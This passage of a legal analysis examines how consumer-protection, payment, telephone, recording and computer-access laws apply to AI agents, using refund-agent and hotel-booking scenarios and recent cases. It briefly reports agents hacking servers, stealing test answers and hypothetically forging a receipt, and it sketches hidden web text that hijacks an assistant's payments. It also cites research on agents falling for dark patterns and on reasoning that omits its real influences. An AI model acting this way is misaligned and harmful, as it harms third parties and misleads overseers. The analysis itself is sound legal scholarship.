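His two positions are consistent if what matters is who directs the software. Rytr's users decided whether to publish a fake review, while OpenAI's researchers set their own agent's task. An agent directed by a customer falls between these cases. If someone tells an assistant to get a refund by any means and it forges a receipt, the user set the goal, but the forgery came from the developer's product. Someone who asked for a forged receipt would be more like one of Rytr's users.

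Unfairness is the natural test for harmful acts, and the FTC's case against the Wyndham hotel chain is a useful precedent. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued the company for failing to protect guests' data. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, even though criminals had stolen the data. A company whose own agent breaks into a system has an even weaker argument that someone else is to blame.

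The difficulty in applying the FTC Act is showing injury to consumers, since it isn't obvious which consumers lost anything when the agent stole test answers from Hugging Face. This may be why the FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. If OpenAI or Anthropic overstated its safeguards to customers, the FTC could instead bring an ordinary deception case, without having to prove that the intrusion injured anyone.

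State law is another obstacle. On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites (Sutton (2026), *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing models. Arkansas wants a pause on testing advanced models (Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

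Florida's statute applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or providing goods and services. Selling ChatGPT plainly counts, but testing an unreleased model inside the company may not. A judge might refuse to stop the testing for that reason, even if she accepted all of Florida's other allegations.

### A refund agent that is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a British clothing shop uses an agent to process refunds, and over a year the agent receives 50,000 valid claims averaging £40. The shop allows extra time to return Christmas presents, but the agent overlooks this in 2% of the valid claims and tells the customer that the deadline has passed. As a result, 1,000 customers lose £40,000 between them. Nobody at the shop intended this or knows about it for most of the year.

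| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| US: deceptive | Yes. The agent gave a false reason that customers would act on. |
| US: unfair | Probably, because the shop could have prevented the loss cheaply. |
| UK: misleading | Yes, if the false deadline would lead the average customer to give up. |
| UK: aggressive | No, unless the agent also made customers take onerous steps, such as sending the same receipt four times. |
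| UK: below the care traders owe | Depends on how the shop tested and monitored the agent. |

The shop's good intentions do little to help it under either misleading-statement test. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a Hungarian cable company had given one customer the wrong end date for his contract. The court held that a false statement to a single consumer was a misleading practice, even though the company had made an honest mistake and the customer could have looked up the date himself. British courts may still find the ruling persuasive, because the British rules descend from the EU directive at issue. An American authority could apply the deception test to the same facts, though it would be unlikely to spend money on a case about one customer.

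If the agent had refused the claims without giving any reason, there would be no false statement, and an American authority would have to argue unfairness. Each customer's loss is small, but the FTC can add the losses together, as in *Orkin*. It would then have to show that the benefits to consumers do not outweigh those losses, and the shop would point out that the agent paid the other 49,000 claims quickly.

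A better comparison is with the same agent when someone checks its refusals. Suppose it also correctly refused 5,000 invalid claims, making 6,000 refusals in all. A member of staff who spent five minutes on each would need 500 hours, which at £18 an hour costs £9,000. If she caught every mistake, the check would save customers £40,000. On these figures, the £9,000 saved by not checking is far too small to outweigh the injury to customers. Checking every refusal would be worthwhile unless the agent wrongly refused fewer than about 0.4% of valid claims. Regulators don't apply the unfairness test this mechanically, but a shop that had done this calculation could defend its decision much more easily.

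Letting customers easily appeal to a person would also help the shop, because consumers can reasonably avoid an injury that they know how to undo. If 600 of the 1,000 customers complained and got their money, the remaining loss would be £16,000, which is still more than the cost of checking. An appeal that went back to the same agent would be worth almost nothing.

The shop's ignorance would become harder to excuse over time. One refusal in six was wrong, so a random sample of 60 would contain about ten mistakes on average. The CMA tells businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges about refunds and to fix problems quickly, especially where an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. It does not promise that doing so will protect a business from liability.

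The CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a shop with a turnover of £20 million, the limit would be £2 million, fifty times what its customers lost. The fine for an honest mistake would presumably be far lower. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the FTC Act itself, but it can negotiate large payments. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including one that it hindered customers who were trying to resolve problems with purchases. Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but an agent can hinder customers just as well.

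### What broad standards offer, and how firms learn them

The case for using these laws is that they already apply. The FTC sued Air AI and Texas settled with Pieces under existing statutes, and the law firm Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states don't need new legislation to regulate the use of AI. Broad standards are also hard to avoid through product design. A vendor can stay outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act by changing its data sources, but giving customers a false deadline is unlawful however the agent is built.

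The argument against relying on a general standard is that firms often learn what it requires only when an authority sues somebody. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed. The appeals court answered that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct might fail the statute's weighing of costs and benefits. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An FTC order telling a company to keep its agents under "reasonable" control could meet the same objection.

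State attorneys general have tried to give notice through advisories. Massachusetts warned in April 2024 that companies may break its consumer law by advertising an AI system as fully automated when people do some of the work, or by claiming without testing that it is as accurate as a human. California added in January 2025 that using AI may be unfair if the harms outweigh the usefulness, and Oregon issued similar guidance in December 2024. The advertising examples are concrete enough for companies to follow. California's warning about harm mostly repeats the legal test, and none of the three documents specifically addresses agents or binds a court.

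A standard's meaning can also change with the people who enforce it. The FTC considered Rytr's conduct unfair in 2024 but not in 2025, although neither the statute nor the facts had changed. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A state could then require a change that the FTC considers deceptive. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The objection is a good one, because deception requires misleading customers, and a company that openly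 adjusts its model to follow a state's law hasn't obviously misled anybody.

How much the lack of notice matters depends on what the agent did. The clothing shop has a weak complaint, because every retailer knows that it must honour its own returns policy, and the CMA has published this example. A company testing a capable agent has a stronger one. It knows that it shouldn't let the agent break into other people's computers, but no American court appears to have decided how much isolation, monitoring or delay in testing consumer law requires. The first company to learn the answer may do so only after the FTC has begun investigating it.

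## Sorting out purchases, calls and recordings made by agents

Unfair-practices law helps a consumer when a business misleads or mistreats them, but much less when every business behaved properly and the consumer's own assistant made the mistake. Suppose the traveller asks for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for the second weekend in May. The assistant books a non-refundable room for the third weekend through an American travel site and pays $600 with the traveller's debit card. The site showed the correct dates, terms and price.

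The traveller can argue that the booking isn't binding, or ask the bank to treat the payment as unauthorised. Different laws govern the two claims, and winning one doesn't guarantee winning the other. If the bank refunds the $600 but the booking is valid, the travel site can still demand payment.

### Whether the booking is binding

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, provides the main rules. Every state except New York has adopted it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program that initiates actions or responds to electronic records without an individual reviewing them. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the terms. The traveller's assistant and the site's checkout system both fit the definition, so the traveller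 cannot get out of the booking merely because no human agreed to it.

It is less clear whether the traveller is responsible for something they had ruled out. In their official comments, the drafters wrote that the intention behind an automated contract comes from how the machine is programmed and used. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm commentary, points out that the programmer and the user may want different things, for instance when a developer builds its assistant to favour a shop it has a deal with. The drafters also foresaw that AI might one day let electronic agents act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened. The federal E-SIGN Act accepts contracts made by electronic agents only if the action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and other law determines when it is.

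According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its initial public offering that it is unclear when an agent's actions create binding obligations for its user. Companies list remote risks as well as likely ones in such documents, but this risk is real when an agent departs from its instructions. When the agent follows them, Proskauer is probably right that the user is responsible by default.

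Treating the assistant as a tool can bind the traveller to a booking that would not bind them if a human assistant had made it. A human assistant told to book only refundable rooms would have no actual authority to book any other kind, so the site could enforce the booking only if the traveller had made the assistant appear to have that authority. Under the tool theory, software has no authority to exceed, so a non-refundable booking is the traveller's own purchase even though it went against their instructions.

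Section 10 of the Act lets consumers out of some mistakes, but not this one. An individual can cancel a transaction if they made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return what they received and take no benefit from it. This protects someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's order form. Here the traveller's own assistant made the error, and the site probably showed it a page on which to check the dates. The traveller has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually lets one side out of a deal only if the other had reason to know of the error or if enforcement would be unconscionable. In one of Proskauer's examples, an assistant reads "two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" as an order for 101 two-packs. A seller might well suspect a mistake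 in that order, but a travel site has no reason to question a booking for a weekend in May.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. However, the other side may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Because this test depends on what each side could expect, not on who made the error, it covers mistakes by the buyer's assistant. The seller probably could not rely on the dog food order, but the Lisbon booking would probably stand. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts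 it.

### Who bears a $600 mistake

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit card payments, and the CFPB's Regulation E sets out the detailed rules. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. Under the official comment, a consumer who lends a card to a relative who spends too much is "fully liable", unless the consumer had told the bank that the relative could no longer use it.

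On one reading, the traveller did the same thing by giving the assistant the card, and so bears the whole $600. On the other, the exception doesn't cover software and the payment was unauthorised. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* would then limit the loss to $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen, and to $500 if they take longer.

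| Reading | Traveller bears | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller gave the assistant access | $600 | Nothing |
| Unauthorised, and the traveller reports it within two business days | At most $50 | At least $550 |
| Unauthorised, and the traveller reports it after a week | Still at most $50 | At least $550 |
| Unauthorised, and made after the traveller had known of a theft for more than two business days without reporting it | At most $500 | At least $100 |

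If the traveller reports late, the bank can charge them beyond the first $50, up to $500 in total, only for payments that went out after the two days and that it shows a prompt report would have stopped. The traveller could argue that they owe nothing, because the two-day limit runs from learning of a loss or theft and nobody lost or stole the card. The cost can grow if the assistant keeps making the same mistake. If a consumer doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement, there is no fixed limit on their liability for later payments that a report would have prevented.

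The reading that favours the traveller has a weakness in Regulation E's definition of a "person" as a human being or an organisation. The traveller can argue that software is neither, so the exception for a person given the card doesn't apply. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, so if the assistant isn't a person, the traveller initiated the payment using a tool. If the supplier is the person, the exception applies because the traveller gave it the card. The traveller's best remaining argument is that they never gave the supplier access, perhaps because the card details stayed in their phone's wallet.

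Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the question between user and bank "largely settled" against the user. The Consumer Bankers Association, the main trade group for US retail banks, is less sure. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) asks whether someone who lets an agent into an account has provided an access device at all. Goodwin's view is more convincing for an honest mistake like the Lisbon booking, because the official comment covers people who exceed their authority.

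The doubts are more justified when an attacker controls the assistant. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text that makes the assistant send $600 to a thief. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a payment as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks a consumer's phone and uses the debit card in its mobile wallet. A payment by a hijacked assistant looks much the same. The consumer's carelessness doesn't raise the limits on liability, so a traveller who ignored a security warning would still be protected.

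The law may therefore protect the traveller from a thief who misuses the assistant but not from the assistant's own mistakes. The two can look identical to the bank, since both payments come from the same assistant with the same credentials. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, but the supplier holds the log showing what happened. Banks have good reason to demand access to those logs, or to refuse payments from agents, as some have begun to do according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

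Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) raises another possible route, because Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer. That seems a poor fit for the Lisbon booking, where the bank sent the right amount to the business that asked for it. The traveller gets clearer protection by telling the bank that the assistant may no longer make payments, which ends the exception for later ones. Deleting the app doesn't count as telling the bank.

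Credit cards give the traveller somewhat more protection. The Truth in Lending Act caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and the merchant normally bears the cost if the dispute succeeds. The travel site delivered exactly what it sold, so the traveller's formal grounds for a dispute are weak, though *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that card issuers can often reverse a purchase if the buyer believes the agent exceeded its authority.

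These protections depend on how the assistant pays. The card networks voluntarily waive cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments and charge merchants fees that help fund the waiver. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents seeking the lowest price will pay by stablecoin or other new methods that lack such rules. Banks earn money from card fees, so they have an interest in raising this concern, but saving $6 on a $600 room is a bad bargain if the payment method offers no refunds.

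That leaves the supplier, the firm best placed to fix the fault. Goodwin finds that statutes don't resolve disputes between users and the suppliers of payment agents, so the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The Lisbon traveller has a better claim because they specified both the weekend and the refund. But suppliers' terms usually disclaim responsibility, and few people would arbitrate over $600. Banks and consumer advocates at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims, partly because of arbitration clauses.

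Visa now requires suppliers of payment agents to register, verify the user's instructions, limit what the agent can do and keep records. A supplier that followed those rules would probably have caught that the weekend was wrong, or at least would be unable to deny the mistake.

### How easily websites steer shopping agents

The mistake in Lisbon was accidental, but websites can also cause mistakes deliberately. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA, the British regulator, found that most agents consumers encounter today are narrow and ask for confirmation before they buy. It warned that more independent agents might not be a "faithful servant", might make costly errors, and might leave people unable to check the agents' decisions or move their own data and preferences to a competitor.

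The CMA gives the example of an agent that watches a customer's spending, cancels unused subscriptions and switches energy or insurance providers. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, audit logs and clear liability if the agent goes beyond its instructions. The CMA doesn't identify an existing rule that creates such liability, and US payment rules mostly make the consumer liable.

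The CMA ran no tests, but several research groups have measured how agents respond to "dark patterns". These are designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and confusing buttons, that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built shopping, streaming and news sites on which they could switch each pattern on or off. When a site contained one dark pattern, agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

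Cuvin, Zhu and Yang's *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested dark patterns in 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real sites. The patterns steered agents to the bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did worse, and warning the agents in their instructions didn't reliably help. *SusBench* (2025) planted dark patterns on 55 real consumer websites. Both people and agents were especially likely to miss pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information.

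The 41% and 70% figures are not directly comparable because each depends on the designs the researchers chose. The experiments also used models from 2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. The *DECEPTICON* result gives some reason to doubt that capability alone will solve the problem, though the experiment is worth repeating with today's models.

Agents can also choose badly when nobody deceives them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly, which is not in itself illegal, gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better product did.

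Manipulation aimed only at agents is harder to classify. Suppose a travel site hides a line in its code telling shopping agents that the most expensive room is the one their user asked for. Under British law, the test is how a practice affects the average consumer, who would never see the line. A regulator could argue that the practice still changes what consumers buy. That seems the better reading, but no court appears to have decided the question. An American regulator could call the hidden line unfair without showing that a person read it, because customers lose money and cannot reasonably avoid the loss.

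### Agents that phone people

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars the use of an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in most calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed in advance, and it has a similar rule for calls to homes. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled the next month that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act.

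In the ruling, the FCC refused to exempt technology said to work like a live operator, so a company cannot avoid the Act by showing that its agent listens, answers questions and sounds like an employee. Trial judges have been free to disagree with the FCC's reading since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), but "artificial" describes a synthetic voice well enough even without that reading.

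A person who receives an unlawful call can recover their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. If a gym's agent calls the mobile phones of 4,000 former members with an offer, without their consent, the gym could owe $2 million, or $6 million at the higher rate. The FCC's rules require written consent for marketing calls, so a phone number on an old membership form is unlikely to be enough. An employer whose hiring agent phones an applicant to arrange an interview is much safer, because the applicant gave their number for that purpose.

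The Act regulates callers, so a company whose agent only answers the phone has no duties under it. It does apply to calls by a consumer's agent, such as when the traveller's assistant uses an artificial voice to phone a small inn in California and the owner answers on a mobile. The owner probably consented by publishing the number for bookings, though that consent would not cover a sales call. The FCC also requires an artificial voice to state at the start who is responsible for the call, so an assistant that opens with "Hi, do you have a room for Friday?" breaks this rule.

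It is harder to say whether the traveller or the supplier made the call. In a 2015 order on calling and texting apps, the FCC looked at who took the steps necessary to place the call. It treated an app as the caller when the app texted the user's contacts on its own initiative, but not when the user chose the recipient and pressed a button. If the traveller told the assistant to ring a particular inn, the traveller looks like the caller. If they only asked for a room, and the assistant chose to phone and found the number, the supplier looks more like the caller, so the supplier's exposure grows as the assistant acts more independently.

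### Agents that listen

An agent that talks on the phone must process what the other person says, which can violate a different statute. California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 bans reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit, or recording a confidential conversation, without the consent of everyone involved. People affected can sue for the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss.

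A business can't eavesdrop on its own customers' calls, because it is a party to them. Claimants therefore accuse the vendor whose software handles the call of eavesdropping, and the business of helping. Courts have disagreed about whether the vendor is an outsider to the call. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California compared a vendor that recorded website visits to a tape recorder held by the website's owner, because nobody alleged that the vendor used the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge of the same court held that a vendor is an outsider if it can use the communications for its own purposes, whether or not it does. He reasoned that the statute separately bans using intercepted information, so courts shouldn't add a use requirement to the ban on reading it.

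Courts have tended to accept the capability test in cases about AI. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu sued over Google software that transcribed customer service calls and could suggest replies to staff. Google said it would not train its models on the calls without its business customers' permission. Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed in February 2025 because Google allegedly had the capability to use the calls.

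*Taylor v. ConverseNow* involves something closer to an agent. The plaintiff phoned a Domino's restaurant, and a vendor's AI voice assistant answered and took her order, including her address and card details. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston allowed her main claims to continue because the plaintiff alleged that the vendor used callers' conversations to improve its own products. The vendor of a voice agent could argue that it is a party to the call because the caller is speaking to its software, but someone ordering from Domino's may not expect that.

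These rulings decided only that the claims could go forward, and claimants have had less success when they needed evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a suit over a shoe company's website chat because there was no evidence that the vendor had read messages in transit. That defence will be less useful to vendors of agents, because an agent has to interpret each sentence as it arrives in order to reply, while a recording service can store a call and read it later.

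Judges have also complained about applying a 1967 statute to modern software. *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* concerned a website's tracking tool. In October 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the website's owner, partly because courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly. He called the law "a total mess" and asked legislators to rewrite it.

The obvious weakness of the capability test is that almost any vendor that stores calls on its servers could use them. The test works better if courts ask what the vendor's contract and system design allow. A company could then reduce its risk by choosing a vendor that has no right to reuse recordings and by telling callers at the start that an AI system from a named vendor is on the line and may record them.

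The same law could apply to a consumer's assistant. When the traveller's assistant phones the California inn, it sends the owner's voice to the supplier's servers. If the supplier may train its models on the call, it counts as an outsider under the test in *Javier*, and the owner could claim $5,000. Similarly, a 2025 suit against Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes, alleges that the company recorded people who had never signed up for the service, without their consent, and used their conversations to train its models.

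### Permission to enter a website

*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent into a website whose owner objects. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon tried to block it, then sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart, which ban unauthorised access to computers. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts, a trial judge granted an injunction in March 2026 because Amazon hadn't agreed to the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. It treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user was accessing Amazon, since Perplexity's servers only received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit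 Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another attempt by Amazon on 10 September, and the case has gone back to the trial court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, and the Ninth Circuit left open other claims, including torts. The decision also depends heavily on how Comet works. If an assistant opened Amazon's pages from its supplier's own servers, the supplier would have a much weaker argument that only the user had accessed the site, even with the same permission from the user.

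## Proving a breach and obtaining a remedy

Amazon could sue Perplexity because it had noticed Perplexity's assistant on its website and tried to block it. Most people affected by an agent have much less evidence. A rejected job applicant, for example, has only one email. To get a remedy, she must find out that an agent was involved, obtain its records, show what went wrong, be someone the statute allows to sue, and persuade a court or regulator to order something useful. She can fail at any of these steps even if the statute plainly covers what happened.

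### Finding out that an agent was involved

Claimants so far have often relied on accidental clues. The web address where Erin Kistler applied to PayPal contained Eightfold's name, and one of Derek Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m. Three patients who sued Cigna lost their claims about its matching software because they could not show that it had handled their requests.

Under the GDPR, a controller must tell people about solely automated decisions, but an employer that thinks its recruiter's review is meaningful won't send that notice. The FCRA's adverse action notice names the agency that supplied a report, so an applicant rejected by an in-house agent gets no notice. An applicant in Europe can ask the employer what data it holds on her and wait a month for the answer. Most American job applicants have no similar right, with California the main exception.

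An FCRA claimant must sue within two years of discovering a violation and no more than five years after it occurred. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a claimant has only one year to sue.

### Obtaining the records

The most useful evidence is usually the log that the software around the model keeps of each action, such as which page the agent opened, which file it bought, or whom it emailed and when. Because the model does not write this log, the record doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

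The older statutes contain no general duty to keep one, though some record-keeping rules come close. Regulation B requires lenders to keep written or recorded information used in evaluating a credit application, usually for 25 months. On a natural reading, this information includes a news story that led the bank's agent to refuse the freelance designer's loan. The FCRA has no equivalent rule for employers.

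In American litigation, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it routinely deletes logs after 30 days and an applicant first complains in the third month, it has probably done nothing wrong. Even when a company loses records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. An applicant who suspects an agent treated them unlawfully should therefore write to both the employer and the vendor immediately, since either may hold the log.

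Public authorities can get records sooner than private claimants. European regulators can order a controller to hand over information and can inspect its premises. American state attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands before they sue. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) notes that most private litigants lack this power. A private claimant usually has to file a case and survive a motion to dismiss before getting records. The patients who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 did not get an order for documents about nH Predict until March 2026. A company using a language model could easily have replaced it several times in that period, and a decision can't be rerun if the original model no longer exists.

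### Why the agent's own explanation proves little

Reed and colleagues warn that if a claimant asks the agent why it rejected her, the answer will be plausible but have "no necessary connection with the truth". A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by predicting words that fit what came before. When asked about a rejection, it produces a reason that fits the file and the result, but it normally has no record of the internal computation that led to that result.

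Reasoning that a model writes before it decides is better evidence, but it can omit factors that influenced the decision. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Models have improved greatly since, so those rates are weak evidence about a current agent. A court would need tests of the model that made the decision.

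The unreliability of an agent's stated reasons can also help a company. Suppose a hiring agent's notes on an applicant include "may retire soon". The employer can argue that this was stray text and that the agent rejected her for lacking a forklift licence. A lender has less room for this argument because Regulation B requires it to give accurate reasons. If it says the reasons its agent gave an applicant were wrong, it admits that it sent her a false notice.

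Claimants therefore do better with claims that depend on what the agent did, because the log can show whether it ordered a background file without a signed authorisation, phoned someone, or gave a customer the wrong deadline. Intentional discrimination is much harder to prove because the claimant must show why the agent acted. Where the law also bans practices that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group, an applicant can compare rejection rates across all 600 candidates without having to prove the agent's reasons.

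### Who has to prove what

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that it complies with the data protection principles. In a 2023 case about hackers who took millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that this duty also applies when an individual sues for compensation, so the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate.

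Failing to demonstrate compliance can itself be a breach. It was one of three findings for which Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over location data in September 2026, according to *Google fined €403m by DPC over GDPR violations* (2026).

Claimants still bear part of the burden of proof. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must prove that she suffered harm and that the breach caused it, although the harm need not be serious.

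An American claimant also usually has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred. Some exceptions matter for agents. A bank has to show that a disputed payment was authorised, and a company whose agent phones people generally has to prove that they consented.

A missing log tends to hurt the employer in Europe and the applicant in the United States. Suppose an applicant alleges that a hiring agent searched for her online, but nobody kept the agent's log. In Europe, the employer cannot show what data it collected or why, which is a problem under the accountability rule whatever the agent did. In the United States, the applicant cannot show that the vendor added web data to her file, so her best argument that the score was a consumer report fails.

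### Who may sue

| Law | Private claimants | Public enforcers | Main obstacle for a private claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone harmed; some consumer and privacy groups on their behalf | National data protection authorities | Proving harm and its cause |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Consumers | FTC, CFPB, other federal agencies, state officials | Showing a concrete injury in federal court |
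| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit applicants | CFPB, other federal agencies, Justice Department | Class punitive damages stop at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower |
| State insurance codes | Depends on the state | State insurance regulators | Many states let only the regulator enforce the claims-handling statute |
| FTC Act | Nobody | FTC | No private suits |
| State UDAP laws | Consumers | State attorneys general | Exempt industries; some states bar class actions |
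| UK unfair-practices law | Consumers, over misleading or aggressive practices | CMA, local trading standards | No class actions of the American kind |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Account holders | CFPB, FTC, bank regulators | The traveller gave the assistant access |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | People called | FCC, state attorneys general | Identifying who made the call |
| California's recording law | People recorded | Prosecutors | Showing that the vendor was an outsider to the call |

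Most courts read the FCRA as letting only public agencies enforce the adverse action notice requirement, so an applicant who never received the notice generally cannot sue over it. She can, however, sue an employer that breached its separate duty to give her a copy of her consumer report before rejecting her.

### How 8,185 claims became 1,853

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report carried an alert. His name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people whose files carried similar alerts, and a jury awarded the class more than $60 million.

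In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that a person needs a concrete injury to claim damages in federal court, even if Congress has created a right to sue. TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports containing misleading alerts about 1,853 members of the class. The Court compared this harm to defamation. The alerts about the other 6,332 members had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period at issue, so those members could not recover damages.

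If a vendor wilfully broke the FCRA's accuracy rules for 10,000 applicants, and the same share of them could claim as in the TransUnion case, about 2,264 people could claim. Statutory damages would then be about $226,000 to $2.3 million, rather than $1 million to $10 million. The share would probably be higher for a hiring vendor, because it normally sends its scores to employers.

Full automation gives the vendor a new argument, though. In a footnote, the Court observed that defamation law generally required evidence that someone had read a document and not merely processed it. If the agent scores an applicant and rejects her before anyone at the employer opens the file, the vendor can say that nobody received the score. It would be perverse if removing the human reader protected the vendor. The applicant's best reply is that losing a real chance of a job is itself a concrete injury, but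 she then has to show that she had one.

The Court was stricter about missing disclosures. TransUnion had sent consumers their files in a defective format, but only Ramirez had shown that this harmed him. That could make it harder for the plaintiffs in *Kistler* to sue in federal court, because they complain largely about paperwork Eightfold never provided. But Eightfold moved the case from state court, so if a federal judge finds no concrete injury, the case goes back to California's courts, which disagree about whether one is needed. Justice Clarence Thomas predicted in his dissent that such cases might end up in state courts.

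### Arbitration clauses

A person who is entitled to sue may have agreed to private arbitration instead. American courts generally enforce such agreements under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, and *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) lets companies use them to prevent class actions. Losing the option of a class action matters most for small losses such as the traveller's $600.

The traveller will usually have accepted the supplier's clause when signing up. The friend whose messages the assistant read never accepted any terms, so she can go to court if she has a claim. A job applicant's position depends on whether she had to accept the vendor's terms before applying.

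Agents also accept terms themselves. When the assistant books a room, it may tick a box agreeing to arbitrate any dispute with the travel site. American courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed the terms and agreed to them, but here no person saw the page. The clause probably still binds the traveller, because electronic agents can form a contract without anyone reading the terms. No court appears to have decided this question.

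Arbitration clauses do not bind public authorities, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). They can also be expensive for companies. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Under British law, a clause that requires a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is unfair, so it would not stop the clothing shop's customers from suing over a £40 refund.

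### How a favourable reading can be lost

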